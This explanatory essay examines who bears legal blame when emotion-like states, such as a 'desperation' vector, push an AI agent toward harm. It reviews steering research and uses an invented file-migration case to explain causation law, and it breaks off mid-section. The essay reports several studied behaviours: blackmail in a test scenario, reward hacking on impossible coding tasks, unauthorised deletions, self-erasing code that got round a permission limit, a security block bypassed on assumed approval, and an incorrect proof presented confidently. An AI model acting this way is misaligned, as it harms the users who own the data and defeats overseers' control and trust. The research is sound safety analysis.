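# Who is to blame when an emotion-like internal state drives an AI agent to cause harm?

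## What does it mean to say that an emotion-like state drove an AI agent to do harm?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can edit files, send messages or run programs, often for long stretches with nobody watching each step. Agents sometimes do damage, and *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) offers a new kind of explanation for some of it. Researchers at Anthropic found patterns inside one of the company's Claude models that correspond to emotions such as desperation. When they strengthened these patterns, the model became more likely to commit certain harmful acts.

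If a desperation-like pattern rises inside an agent just before it destroys somebody's data, it is natural to say that desperation drove the agent to do it. The law sometimes treats people who act under strong emotion more leniently, but an agent owns nothing and cannot pay for the damage it causes. Any blame has to fall on people and companies, chiefly those who trained the model, built a product from it or gave the agent its task.

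### From language model to agent

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a series of short pieces, called tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. Repeating this step produces sentences. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts.

On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, treats some of that text as commands, runs them and feeds the results back as more text. For instance, when an agent is moving files, the model writes a copy command, the harness runs it and returns an error message, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the harness's parts as the loop, the tools, the management of what the model sees, and the guardrails. In its guidance on trustworthy agents, Anthropic attributes an agent's behaviour to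 several layers working together, and warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefit of a well-trained model. Different companies often control these layers, which is one reason blame is hard to place.

### Emotion vectors and steering

A model passes text through many layers of arithmetic before producing the next token. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token. Researchers call these numbers activations, and this is what they mean by a model's internal activity. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites earlier work that found such directions for sentiment and a range of other concepts.

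An emotion vector is the direction for one emotion concept. To find these vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character experiences that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. For desperation, for example, this leaves what distinguishes desperate stories from emotional stories in general. They then removed directions that also vary in emotionally neutral text.

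A probe measures how far the model's current activations extend along the vector's direction. The readings depend on meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same study, reports that the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell as the dose became life-threatening.

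Steering changes the activations that a probe only measures. If *a* stands for the activations at some layer, *L* for their typical length and *v* for the emotion vector scaled to length one, the steered activations are *a* + α*Lv*. α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α subtracts the emotion. Steering can test whether desperation contributes to cheating, while a probe can show only that the two occur together. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding desperation made blackmail and cheating on coding tests more frequent.

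Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current or next stretch of text, so these states are unlike moods, which persist. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own part in the conversation when the story ends. The model can still keep track of an emotional situation through a long job because it draws on the earlier text at every step.

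### Why a model would represent emotions, and what nobody is claiming

These emotion-like states come from how developers train the models. During pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. Representing emotion helps it do this, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. During post-training, the developer teaches the model to play the character of a helpful assistant. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about human behaviour. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose idea of a character's feelings affects the performance.

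Sofroniew and colleagues call the result functional emotions, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of humans under an emotion and produced by internal representations of that emotion. They say this does not imply any subjective experience. Outside assessments are, if anything, more reserved. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with what emotions do in animals and humans, and objects that Claude's representations alter its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as a biological emotion does.

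Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the vectors represent emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation may instead represent a situation with few options left and no way forward. If so, the situation produces both the desperation signal and the cheating, and steering works only to the extent that the emotion overlaps with the situation. The published results do not rule this out. A developer who reduced the desperation signal might therefore leave the behaviour unchanged.

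Saying that an emotion-like state drove an agent to do harm means that a representation of the emotion was active before the act and made the act more likely. The claim leaves open whether the agent felt anything, and whether the state was the only cause or even the main one.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the company that trained the model. The deployer is the company that built the model into a product or service and set its instructions, tools and permissions. The user is the person or firm that gave the agent its task. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic makes much the same distinction between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and end users.

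In an April 2026 accident, different companies developed the model, supplied the agent and used it. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS founder Jer Crane said the agent had been doing a routine task and nobody had asked it to delete anything (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). He blamed "systemic failures" across the industry more than any one product, and said two days later that the company had its data back. Nobody reported an emotion-like state, but this division of roles is typical.

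One company can also fill two or all three of these roles. A laboratory that sells its own coding agent is both developer and deployer. In 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on a very difficult cybersecurity benchmark when they broke out of the test environment into another company's servers. OpenAI filled all three roles, so there was no separate deployer or user to share the blame. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, suggest that the pressure of near-impossible tasks may help explain such incidents.

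### Four routes to an induced state

A model's activations depend on its weights and the text it is processing, unless somebody alters them directly, which is called steering. The developer sets the weights. The deployer and the user supply most of the text, either by writing it or by choosing the task that generates it. People can therefore induce an emotion-like state in four ways: through training, the deployer's instructions and task design, the user's messages, and steering.

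Training affects how readily a state arises. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inherited its emotion vectors from pretraining, and post-training then changed how they activate, increasing activation of "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreasing that of "exasperated". The effect of post-training varies between developers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) compared three families of open models before and after post-training, scoring the distress in their replies from 0 to 10. The families scored broadly alike before post-training. Afterwards, Google's Gemma expressed more distress, while Qwen and OLMo expressed less. When continuing a neutral opening, the post-trained Gemma model expressed high frustration in 6% of cases, and the other two never did. These scores mainly measure what the models write, which can differ from the internal states a probe would detect.

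A deployer can put more pressure on an agent through its standing instructions, but studies conflict on whether this makes the agent behave worse. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed ten models in a simulated market where they picked internet memes to post and earned points for popularity. When the rules said that an agent would be eliminated if it missed its target, every model chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from the elimination rule, not from threatening language. By contrast, in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) told five models playing puzzle games that their existence depended on winning and that failure meant replacement. This made little difference to how often they cheated, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. Perhaps a threat has more effect as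 an actual rule of a long game than as a sentence in a prompt. Neither team examined the models' internal states, so we don't know whether the threats raised anything like desperation.

The design of the task has firmer support as a cause. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the puzzles became harder. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues examined the internal states of three open models. They built a vector for a task "going badly" from stories about everyday jobs such as tuning a piano or fixing a leak. In the Qwen model, about a third of this vector lies along emotion directions, with "desperate" and "overwhelmed" among the closest. They then told the models that a fix had failed, varying the count from the first failure to the twentieth. The reading along this vector climbed until about the tenth failure and then levelled off. There was no comparable rise when they instead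 increased the number of seconds the test had taken, which was given in the same message. A deployer who leaves an agent to retry an impossible job, with no way to stop, therefore creates the conditions in which this state builds.

Users add to the text turn by turn. Soligo and colleagues gave models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer. Over eight turns, the average frustration score of the largest Gemma model rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of its conversations reached a score of 5 or higher. The rejections were neutral in tone ("No, that's not right. Try again."), so a user can produce this effect without being abusive. Outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of conversations reached that score, so how much a user's conduct matters depends heavily on which model the developer shipped.

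Steering bypasses the text. It requires access to the model while it runs, which in practice means having the weights. The developer has them, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but a customer who uses a model over the internet ordinarily does not. Steering can also push a model much harder than ordinary events do. The steering strengths that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found effective in Qwen were about ten times the rise that occurred naturally before the model cheated.

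### The running case

In an invented case, a software firm sells an agent that moves customers' files from old storage to new. The firm built the agent on a model that another company, the developer, had trained. The firm wrote in the agent's standing instructions that it would replace the agent if a migration failed. It also let the agent delete files but gave it no way to stop and ask a human for help.

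A photo studio buys the service. Its technician sets a time limit too short for any honest transfer and berates the agent each time an attempt fails. The firm's verification test passes when every file on the old drive also appears on the new one. After the last failure, the agent deletes the uncopied files from the old drive, and the test passes. The deleted files include the only copy of a private archive belonging to one of the studio's clients, who loses $100,000. Nobody had steered the model or wanted the archive deleted. The developer later runs the record of the job back through the model with a probe and finds that the "desperation" reading rose with each failure and peaked just before the deletion.

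The client could sue the developer, the software firm or the studio, either for negligence or under strict liability. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The client might argue, for example, that a careful software firm would have let the agent stop and report that the job was impossible. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, because the law assigns the risk to a particular party, as many legal systems do with the makers of defective products.

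Under either heading, the client normally has to show causation, usually starting with the but-for test. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, and a single loss can have several. If the archive would have survived had the firm provided a way to stop, and would also have survived had the technician allowed enough time, then the firm's omission and the technician's deadline are both but-for causes. The desperation is also a but-for cause if the agent would not have deleted the files had that state never risen. The reading peaked just before the deletion, but that is not enough to show whether the agent would have deleted the files anyway.

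## How good is the evidence that these states cause harmful behaviour?

There is good experimental evidence that altering emotion vectors changes how often a model misbehaves in tests, but much less evidence that these states cause harm when people use released models. The effect can reverse from one task to another. Steering toward desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more, but steering toward negative emotions made a later Claude model less likely to take destructive actions. Researchers also disagree about whether the vectors represent emotions.

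### How the researchers built and checked the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues built the emotion vectors from about 205,000 stories on 100 topics. For thirty of the emotions, they read a random sample of the stories to check that the intended emotion was present. They averaged each story's activations only from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.

If *m*ₑ is the average over all the stories about emotion *e*, and *m̄* is the average across all the emotions, the first version of the vector is

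*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m̄*

Some of these vectors also responded to features of the text that had nothing to do with emotion, which is why the researchers corrected them using neutral text. They took the directions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on along which activations on that text vary most, enough of them to cover half of the variation, and subtracted the part of each vector that lay along them:

*w*ₑ = *v*ₑ − Σₖ (*v*ₑ · *u*ₖ)*u*ₖ

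The main findings also held for the uncorrected vectors. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the activations seem to represent the emotion that will shape the next words.

To check the vectors, the researchers wrote twelve messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it, and the matching vectors responded strongly. In one message, a user had been out of work for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. This message describes both a desperate person and a situation with almost no options left, so a vector that responds to it could be tracking either. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that some confounds of this kind probably remain.

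The researchers first tested steering on the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into scores using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard chess scale, a 212-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the correlation between each vector's readings and the model's unsteered preferences (r = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). This is a good sign that the model uses whatever the vectors represent. However, the steering was strong, with each added vector half as long as a typical activation.

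### The blackmail test

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace Alex, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair, which Claude could threaten to expose.

The "desperate" reading first rises while the model reads emails in which the officer begs a colleague to keep quiet, because the vectors also track other people's emotions. It then rises during the model's own reasoning as Alex, spikes as the model notes that only seven minutes remain and decides on blackmail, and returns to normal once the model goes back to routine emails.

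Sofroniew and colleagues then used steering to test whether desperation contributed to the decision. Without steering, the model chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. Steering away from "calm" produced extreme responses, including one in which the model wrote in capital letters that its choice was blackmail or death. All these results come from an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, saved during training. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

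The "calm" result comes closest to showing what would have happened without the desperation, but adding calm is not the same as removing desperation. The two tests also aren't fully independent, because the "calm" vector makes the word "desperate" less likely, so adding one emotion may partly subtract the other.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The officer would be no better off for having escaped the blackmail. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model then hesitated less. Some negative emotions may therefore restrain a model, so we can't conclude that negative emotions in general make it dangerous.

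### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

The second set of tests concerned reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting how the work is checked. The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose requirements it could not honestly meet. One task required a function that could add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked for those lists but not for lists in general.

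The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the model's shortcut passed the tests. Across similar tasks, steering the model toward "desperate" increased cheating and steering it toward "calm" reduced cheating.

Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's text then included outbursts in capitals, questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. Adding "desperation" led to just as much cheating, but in some cases the model's reasoning was methodical and showed no sign of emotion. Somebody reading an agent's messages could therefore miss the state.

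Damage from steering is a poor explanation for the composed cheating, because a model that finds a shortcut and explains it in orderly steps is still working. Steering can damage a model, however. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering toward joy left the text fluent, but steering toward anger reduced it mostly to garbled profanity. A model in that condition might fail a safety test merely because it no longer works properly.

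### When positive emotions make a model more destructive

The strongest contrary evidence also comes from Anthropic, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. This one includes an experiment on destructive actions by coding agents, meaning actions that were hard to reverse and that the user had not properly authorised, such as deleting files without being asked, or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

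The researchers took real sessions in which an agent used by Anthropic staff had done something destructive. They cut each record off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. The model could either act at once or write out its reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it was generally less likely to do damage, apparently because the risks became more prominent.

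Steering toward positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less and act destructively more often. Steering toward negative states such as frustration and paranoia, or toward character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect. The pattern also held without steering, with positive readings higher and negative readings lower before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think in an otherwise similar session.

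Anthropic found the result somewhat unexpected. It suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate. The result conflicts with the tests on Sonnet 4.5, where "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are similar to "calm", but they made Mythos Preview more destructive.

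The difference may depend on whether the agent has a good alternative to find. An agent about to delete the wrong files can stop and ask, and a moment's reflection may lead it to do so. An impossible test has no honest solution, so reflection may just help the agent find a dishonest one. But the two experiments also used different models and different emotions. Anthropic's examples of negative states in the destructive-action experiment were frustration and paranoia, and desperation might have different effects. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

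This experiment has limits too. It began with sessions that had already gone wrong, so it measures what leads a model to act destructively at a dangerous moment, not how often such moments arise. The researchers also tried many vectors and reported the groups that had reliable effects, so the result is more an exploratory finding than a test of a prediction made in advance. They used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which took destructive actions more often than the final one. However, the sessions came from real work, so they are closer to ordinary use than an invented blackmail plot is.

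The published experiments don't settle even whether a rising desperation reading should have made the agent in the running case more or less likely to delete the uncopied files. In deleting them, the agent is cheating on the verification test, which resembles the coding tasks where desperation increased cheating. But it is also destroying data without permission, which resembles the actions that negative emotions made less likely.

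### Desperation and failure in Mythos Preview

Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic reports results that look more like those for Sonnet 4.5. When Mythos Preview failed repeatedly at a task, its "desperate" and "frustrated" readings rose, and in some cases they were high before it cheated. Anthropic did not use steering in these cases, and says only that representations of negative emotion may cause some bad behaviour.

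In one example, a user asked the model to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model soon noticed that the problem was missing information but tried anyway, and its "desperate" reading climbed as it got stuck. The reading dropped when the model decided to set the free variables to zero, which reduced the problem to a trivial case. It worked on this approach 56 times, and the reading spiked again when it briefly doubted that the approach would work. By the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings had risen, and the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

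In the other example, the user asked a simple question, but the tool the model needed returned no output. The model tried 847 times. Frustration peaked early, while desperation built gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, such as passing information out through file names and network requests. It wrote comments in its code describing its hacks as desperate. But it finally drafted an apology that honestly admitted it couldn't answer, so a high desperation reading alone doesn't show that a model is about to deceive anyone.

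### Emotions or situations?

The functional-emotions hypothesis is that a representation of desperation itself drives the behaviour. Peiris argues that these results better fit the situational-context hypothesis, on which the "desperate" vector represents a situation with few options left. On this view, the model also represents features such as whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and it produces what usually follows such situations in its training text.

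One of Peiris's three main arguments for the situational hypothesis is that "paranoid" and "perfectionist" had the same effect on destructive actions. Paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism is a character trait, so a shared emotion can't easily explain this result. Both might instead make the model treat its situation as one that calls for care. The argument is strong, but two different causes can also produce the same behaviour.

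Desperation also falls as soon as the model finds a way forward, honest or not. In the failed proof, satisfaction rose although the model had proved nothing. Peiris takes this as a sign that the vectors follow the situation. But this evidence doesn't separate the hypotheses well, because emotions normally respond to how things seem, and a person who wrongly believes that a proof works also feels relieved.

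Peiris also notes that the model sometimes cheated while sounding composed, and argues that if desperation were the cause, adding more of it should make the model sound desperate. This argument has some force, since the definition of functional emotions covers expression as well as behaviour. But people can act out of desperation while keeping a level tone, and Sonnet 4.5's post-training had already reduced its more intense emotions. Peiris goes too far in saying that desperation steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that it increased cheating, in some cases without any emotional tone.

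The steering data can't decide between the hypotheses, because steering adds the whole vector at once. Suppose that the "desperate" vector is the sum of two parts,

*w* = *s* + *r*

where *s* represents having few options left and *r* is whatever else belongs to desperation. Adding *w* adds both parts. If cheating then rises, at least one of them must matter, but the result doesn't show which. To find out, researchers could steer with *s* and *r* separately. The partial overlap that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found in Qwen, between emotion directions and their vector for a task going badly, suggests that the two are related but not identical.

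Peiris proposes a different test, which compares emotion vectors with the features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Researchers choose the emotion words in advance, but they name the autoencoder's features afterwards, by looking at the text that activates each one. Researchers can therefore find things they hadn't thought to look for.

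Anthropic used such features to study two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it got round a permission limit with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a margin of error so that its answer would look less suspicious. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but Anthropic did not report emotion readings for these episodes, which Peiris suggests taking. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the concealment features were active, something important to the behaviour would lie outside the emotion vectors.

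Peiris also proposes the reverse comparison, searching the episodes of repeated failure for features linked to cheating. If these features became active before or as the desperation reading rose, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation.

Neither comparison would fully settle the matter. Flat emotion readings during concealment would show that emotion vectors miss some kinds of misconduct, but desperation might still drive cheating on impossible tasks. Timing is also weak evidence of cause, since one representation can come before another without producing it. Peiris accepts that identifying the right representation would take further experiments that intervene in the model. Peiris also says the rival hypothesis is hard to disprove, but the situational hypothesis has the same weakness if each new pattern of readings can be explained by describing another situation.

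*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* raises a separate doubt about the word "emotion". It draws on affective neuroscience to point out that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the researchers found one consistent direction for each emotion in Claude. This difference is evidence against a close analogy with people but not against the steering results, since a direction can affect behaviour whatever it is called.

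Which of the two hypotheses is correct matters less for assigning blame than for deciding what the developer should fix. Under both hypotheses, the deletion in the running case happened because the agent had a deadline it could not meet and no way to stop.

### Evidence from other models

Other researchers have reproduced some of this work, mostly the early parts. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 124 million and 3 billion weights. In all nine, steering toward an emotion moved the activations in the expected direction. For example, steering toward "desperate" raised the "desperate" reading. The size of the change ranged from 17 to 7,591 across emotions and models, but much of this variation came from differences in how the models' activations are arranged, so readings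 from different models can't be compared directly.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* went further by examining the text itself. Three raters, who did not know which way the researchers had steered each passage, all agreed that the emotional tone had shifted as intended. Together, these studies make it likely that emotion directions are common in language models and affect what the models write. However, changing the tone of a passage is a much smaller effect than making an agent blackmail somebody or delete a database.

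The work on Qwen by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues comes closer to harmful behaviour, since steering with their vector affected cheating. But the vector represented a situation more than an emotion, and the steering that had this effect was unnaturally strong. The result supports the general claim that an internal state linked to failure can promote cheating, and it fits Peiris's hypothesis at least as well as the emotional one.

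### Evidence from later Claude models

Anthropic has continued to use emotion probes to monitor training. Its *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. During most of that model's post-training, the company ran the probes on every transcript and reviewed the most worrying results.

An unexpected reading for boredom led to a transcript in which a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's stored history and used it. Nothing in the task forbade looking there, but the agent presented the choice as ordinary engineering and didn't mention it in its final report. A probe for resignation picked out a very long session in which the agent decided to stop work, and a probe for anxiety picked out a conversation in which the model replied sympathetically to a furious user.

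These cases suggest that cheating doesn't always come with desperation. They don't show what boredom or anxiety contributes, because they didn't involve steering. A review of only the most striking transcripts also can't show how often a high reading is followed by bad behaviour and how often it isn't.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 points to a cause unrelated to emotion. Anthropic studied the model's internals with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short written descriptions. In one session, a security rule blocked the model from deleting rows from a live database. The model considered handing the job back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. The descriptions from just before it acted suggested that the model was treating the user as having already approved, although the user had not.

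The tool can invent details, so a single description is weak evidence. But Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) also lists imagined approval among the patterns found in that model. If an agent that imagined it had approval destroyed a customer's data while its desperation reading was high, the mistaken belief might explain the deletion better than the emotion would. A probe that measured only emotions would miss that belief. Both studies used early snapshots of the models.

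Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the system card's model welfare assessment. In the Mythos Preview card, that assessment contained the results on desperation and failure.

### What holds for released models

The findings about how emotion vectors work apply to a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has directions that respond to emotional content, and steering along them changes its stated preferences. The preference results may not carry over to later models in the same form. Peiris notes that in the Mythos Preview system card, the readings on tasks models preferred were more closely related to an emotion's intensity than to its pleasantness.

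The evidence on harmful behaviour comes from narrower conditions. The blackmail rates were measured on an unreleased snapshot in an invented scenario. The coding results come from tasks that the researchers deliberately made impossible, although deployers can create similar tasks by accident. The results on destructive actions began with real work, but they come from an early version of a model that Anthropic never made generally available.

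Ordinary use produces the conditions in which these states arise. Anthropic found that task failure accounted for almost all the negative emotion that Mythos 5.1 expressed in deployment. Serious misconduct seems to be much rarer. When the company monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, although a widely used agent could still produce many such cases. Anthropic did not link the cases it found to any emotion.

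Steering experiments also don't show how much a naturally occurring state contributes. In Mythos Preview, moderately strengthening a feature for unsafe code sometimes increased misconduct, but strengthening it further made the model refuse to continue. Because the effect changes direction with strength, researchers can't simply scale it down to estimate what a smaller, natural rise would do. To measure that, they would have to take unsteered runs in which desperation rose by itself, remove only that rise, and count how often the model still took the harmful action.

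## Can interpretability show what caused one particular harm?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, can rarely show by itself that an emotion-like state caused one particular harm. It can show that the state was present, and steering can show that such states affect behaviour. For most claims, a more direct test is to run the same job many times without the threat, abuse or deadline and count how often the agent still does the damage. But to run this test, the injured person usually needs help from the companies they are suing.

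### General and specific causation

Courts have faced a similar problem with drugs and chemicals. In lawsuits over toxic substances, the injured person must prove both that the substance can cause the injury (general causation) and that it caused this person's injury (specific causation), according to *Differential Etiology* by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues. Studies of groups mainly help with general causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) makes the same distinction for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

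Steering experiments resemble these group studies. Those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are good evidence that whatever the "desperate" vector represents can cause blackmail and cheating in that model. Specific causation in the running case is the separate claim that the agent would have left the uncopied files alone if its desperation had not risen.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the example of Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. Ann can use trial results to estimate how likely aspirin is to help next time. But whether it helped last time depends on what would have happened if she hadn't taken it, which nobody can observe.

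### The probability of causation

In Dawid and colleagues' imagined trial, 30% of people who take aspirin recover, compared with 12% of people who don't. Among 100 people like Ann who take it, at most 12 of the 30 recoveries would have happened anyway, so aspirin caused at least 18. The probability that it caused Ann's recovery is therefore at least 18/30, or 60%. If *p*₁ is the rate of the outcome with the suspected cause and *p*₀ is the baseline rate without it, then

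probability of causation ≥ 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. The formula gives more than 50% when the suspected cause more than doubles the rate, and some courts have used this doubling as a threshold. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists several examples, including a 2001 case in which a federal court in New York excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that epidemiological evidence must show a more than doubled risk to be sufficient.

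In the blackmail test, the baseline rate was 22%, so the raised rate would have to pass 44% for the formula to give more than 50%. If steering raised the rate to 50%, the probability that the added desperation caused any one instance of blackmail would be at least 1 − 22/50, or 56%. If steering raised it only to 33%, the minimum probability would also be 33%. That wouldn't show that desperation was probably not the cause, because the true probability could be as high as 100%.

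*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that the formula gives an exact answer only under two assumptions. One is monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome. If desperation causes blackmail in some runs and prevents it in others, the two effects partly cancel, and the formula understates how often desperation was responsible. Emotion vectors may well violate this assumption, because strong anger made Sonnet 4.5 throw away its leverage, and steering toward negative emotions made Mythos Preview less destructive.

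The other assumption is no confounding, meaning that nothing else influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. This assumption is safe in a steering experiment because the researchers decide which runs receive the vector. In a real job, an impossible deadline may raise desperation and also make deletion more likely in some other way. Jobs with high desperation readings would then include more deletions even if desperation had no effect, and the formula might not give even a reliable minimum.

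Records of ordinary use can help show what caused a particular harm. In one version of the aspirin example, Dawid and colleagues combine the trial with data on people who chose whether to take the drug, and the minimum probability of causation rises from 60% to 100%. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the developer's and deployer's logs of many ordinary jobs.

A further bias favours defendants. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that some harms would have happened later anyway. If desperation made an agent delete files at noon instead of at three, a comparison of the day's totals would show no effect, even though the owner might have rescued the files in those three hours.

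### Why steered rates may not apply to natural states

Desperation rises by itself in the blackmail scenario even without steering. The 22% baseline therefore already includes some desperation, and the 56% above is the probability that *extra* desperation made the difference. In the running case nobody added any, so the relevant comparison is between the agent as it was and the same agent without its natural rise in desperation. Nobody has published the blackmail rate with that rise removed. The formula would give more than 50% for the natural rise only if that rate were below 11%.

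Steering can also be much stronger than a natural state, as it was in Qwen. A researcher may apply the same steering throughout a run, while a natural reading changes from one token to the next. And if Peiris is right that the vectors are a proxy for the situation, steering may change behaviour through a different mechanism from the one at work in an ordinary job.

An expert who applied a rate from an invented blackmail scenario to a file migration would therefore be making a large assumption, especially if the agent ran on a different model.

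### The human act behind the state

In a negligence claim, the question is usually whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had been careful. Here, the software firm wrote a threat into the agent's instructions, the agent's desperation rose, and the agent deleted the files. The client isn't suing over the desperation, so they can connect the threat to the deletion without proving what happened inside the agent.

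*Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid and Murtas, 2014) derives limits on the probability of causation when a cause works only through an intermediate step. This condition is hard to accept for a language model, because the text of a threat might lead the agent to treat passing the test as the purpose of the job, with or without any desperation.

Relying on the state can even weaken a claim. Suppose the threat could have caused the deletion only through desperation, and the client shows a 70% probability that the threat produced the desperation and a 70% probability that the desperation produced the deletion. If the two links are independent, the probability of the whole chain is 49%, so the client falls short of the more-likely-than-not standard for the claim, despite meeting it for each link.

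### Replaying the job

A replay test examines the human act directly. The investigators restore a copy of the original drives, load the same model with the same harness and instructions, and run the migration many times. The results vary because a model normally chooses each token partly at random. The investigators then change one thing, such as the threat, and run the migration the same number of times again. Comparing the two sets of runs is close to a randomised trial in which every patient is the same person.

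The table gives invented results for the running case. The last column applies the formula to each change.

| Version of the job | Runs in which the agent deletes the uncopied files | Minimum probability that the original condition caused the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 60% | |
| No threat of replacement | 48% | 20% |
| Neutral replies instead of abuse | 54% | 10% |
| Enough time for an honest transfer | 6% | 90% |
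| A way to stop and ask for help | 12% | 80% |

On these figures, the technician's deadline and the firm's failure to provide a way to stop were each more likely than not a but-for cause. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one harm can have several causes, and Dawid and colleagues point out that the probabilities of those causes needn't sum to 1. The evidence about the abuse is much weaker because, with 200 runs of each version, a difference of six percentage points could easily be chance.

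The answer also depends on what investigators substitute for the condition they remove. Dawid and colleagues observe that if Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Likewise, the technician could have set no deadline or a realistic one, and could have replied neutrally or not at all. For negligence, the natural comparison is with what a careful person would have done. Soligo and colleagues found that even neutral rejections raised Gemma's frustration, so replacing abuse with "try again" might change little in a similar model.

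Investigators can miss a cause if they remove only one condition at a time. If either the threat or the abuse alone would have been enough to produce the deletion, removing just one leaves the deletion rate almost unchanged, so neither appears to be a cause. The investigators should also remove both together.

They must also decide where each replay starts. Anthropic restarted its destructive-action sessions just before the harmful step, which saves a lot of computing when the harm is rare. But by then the agent has already written pages of text under the threat. Deleting the threat from the instructions at that point leaves its influence in those pages, so the test may understate the threat's effect. To measure the effect of a human act, they should start the replay before it. They then need a stand-in for the technician's later messages, because the original replies may no longer fit what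 the agent does.

Sakib and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they changed the elimination rule in their simulated market, but a replay would use the agent and the job that produced the loss.

### What activations add

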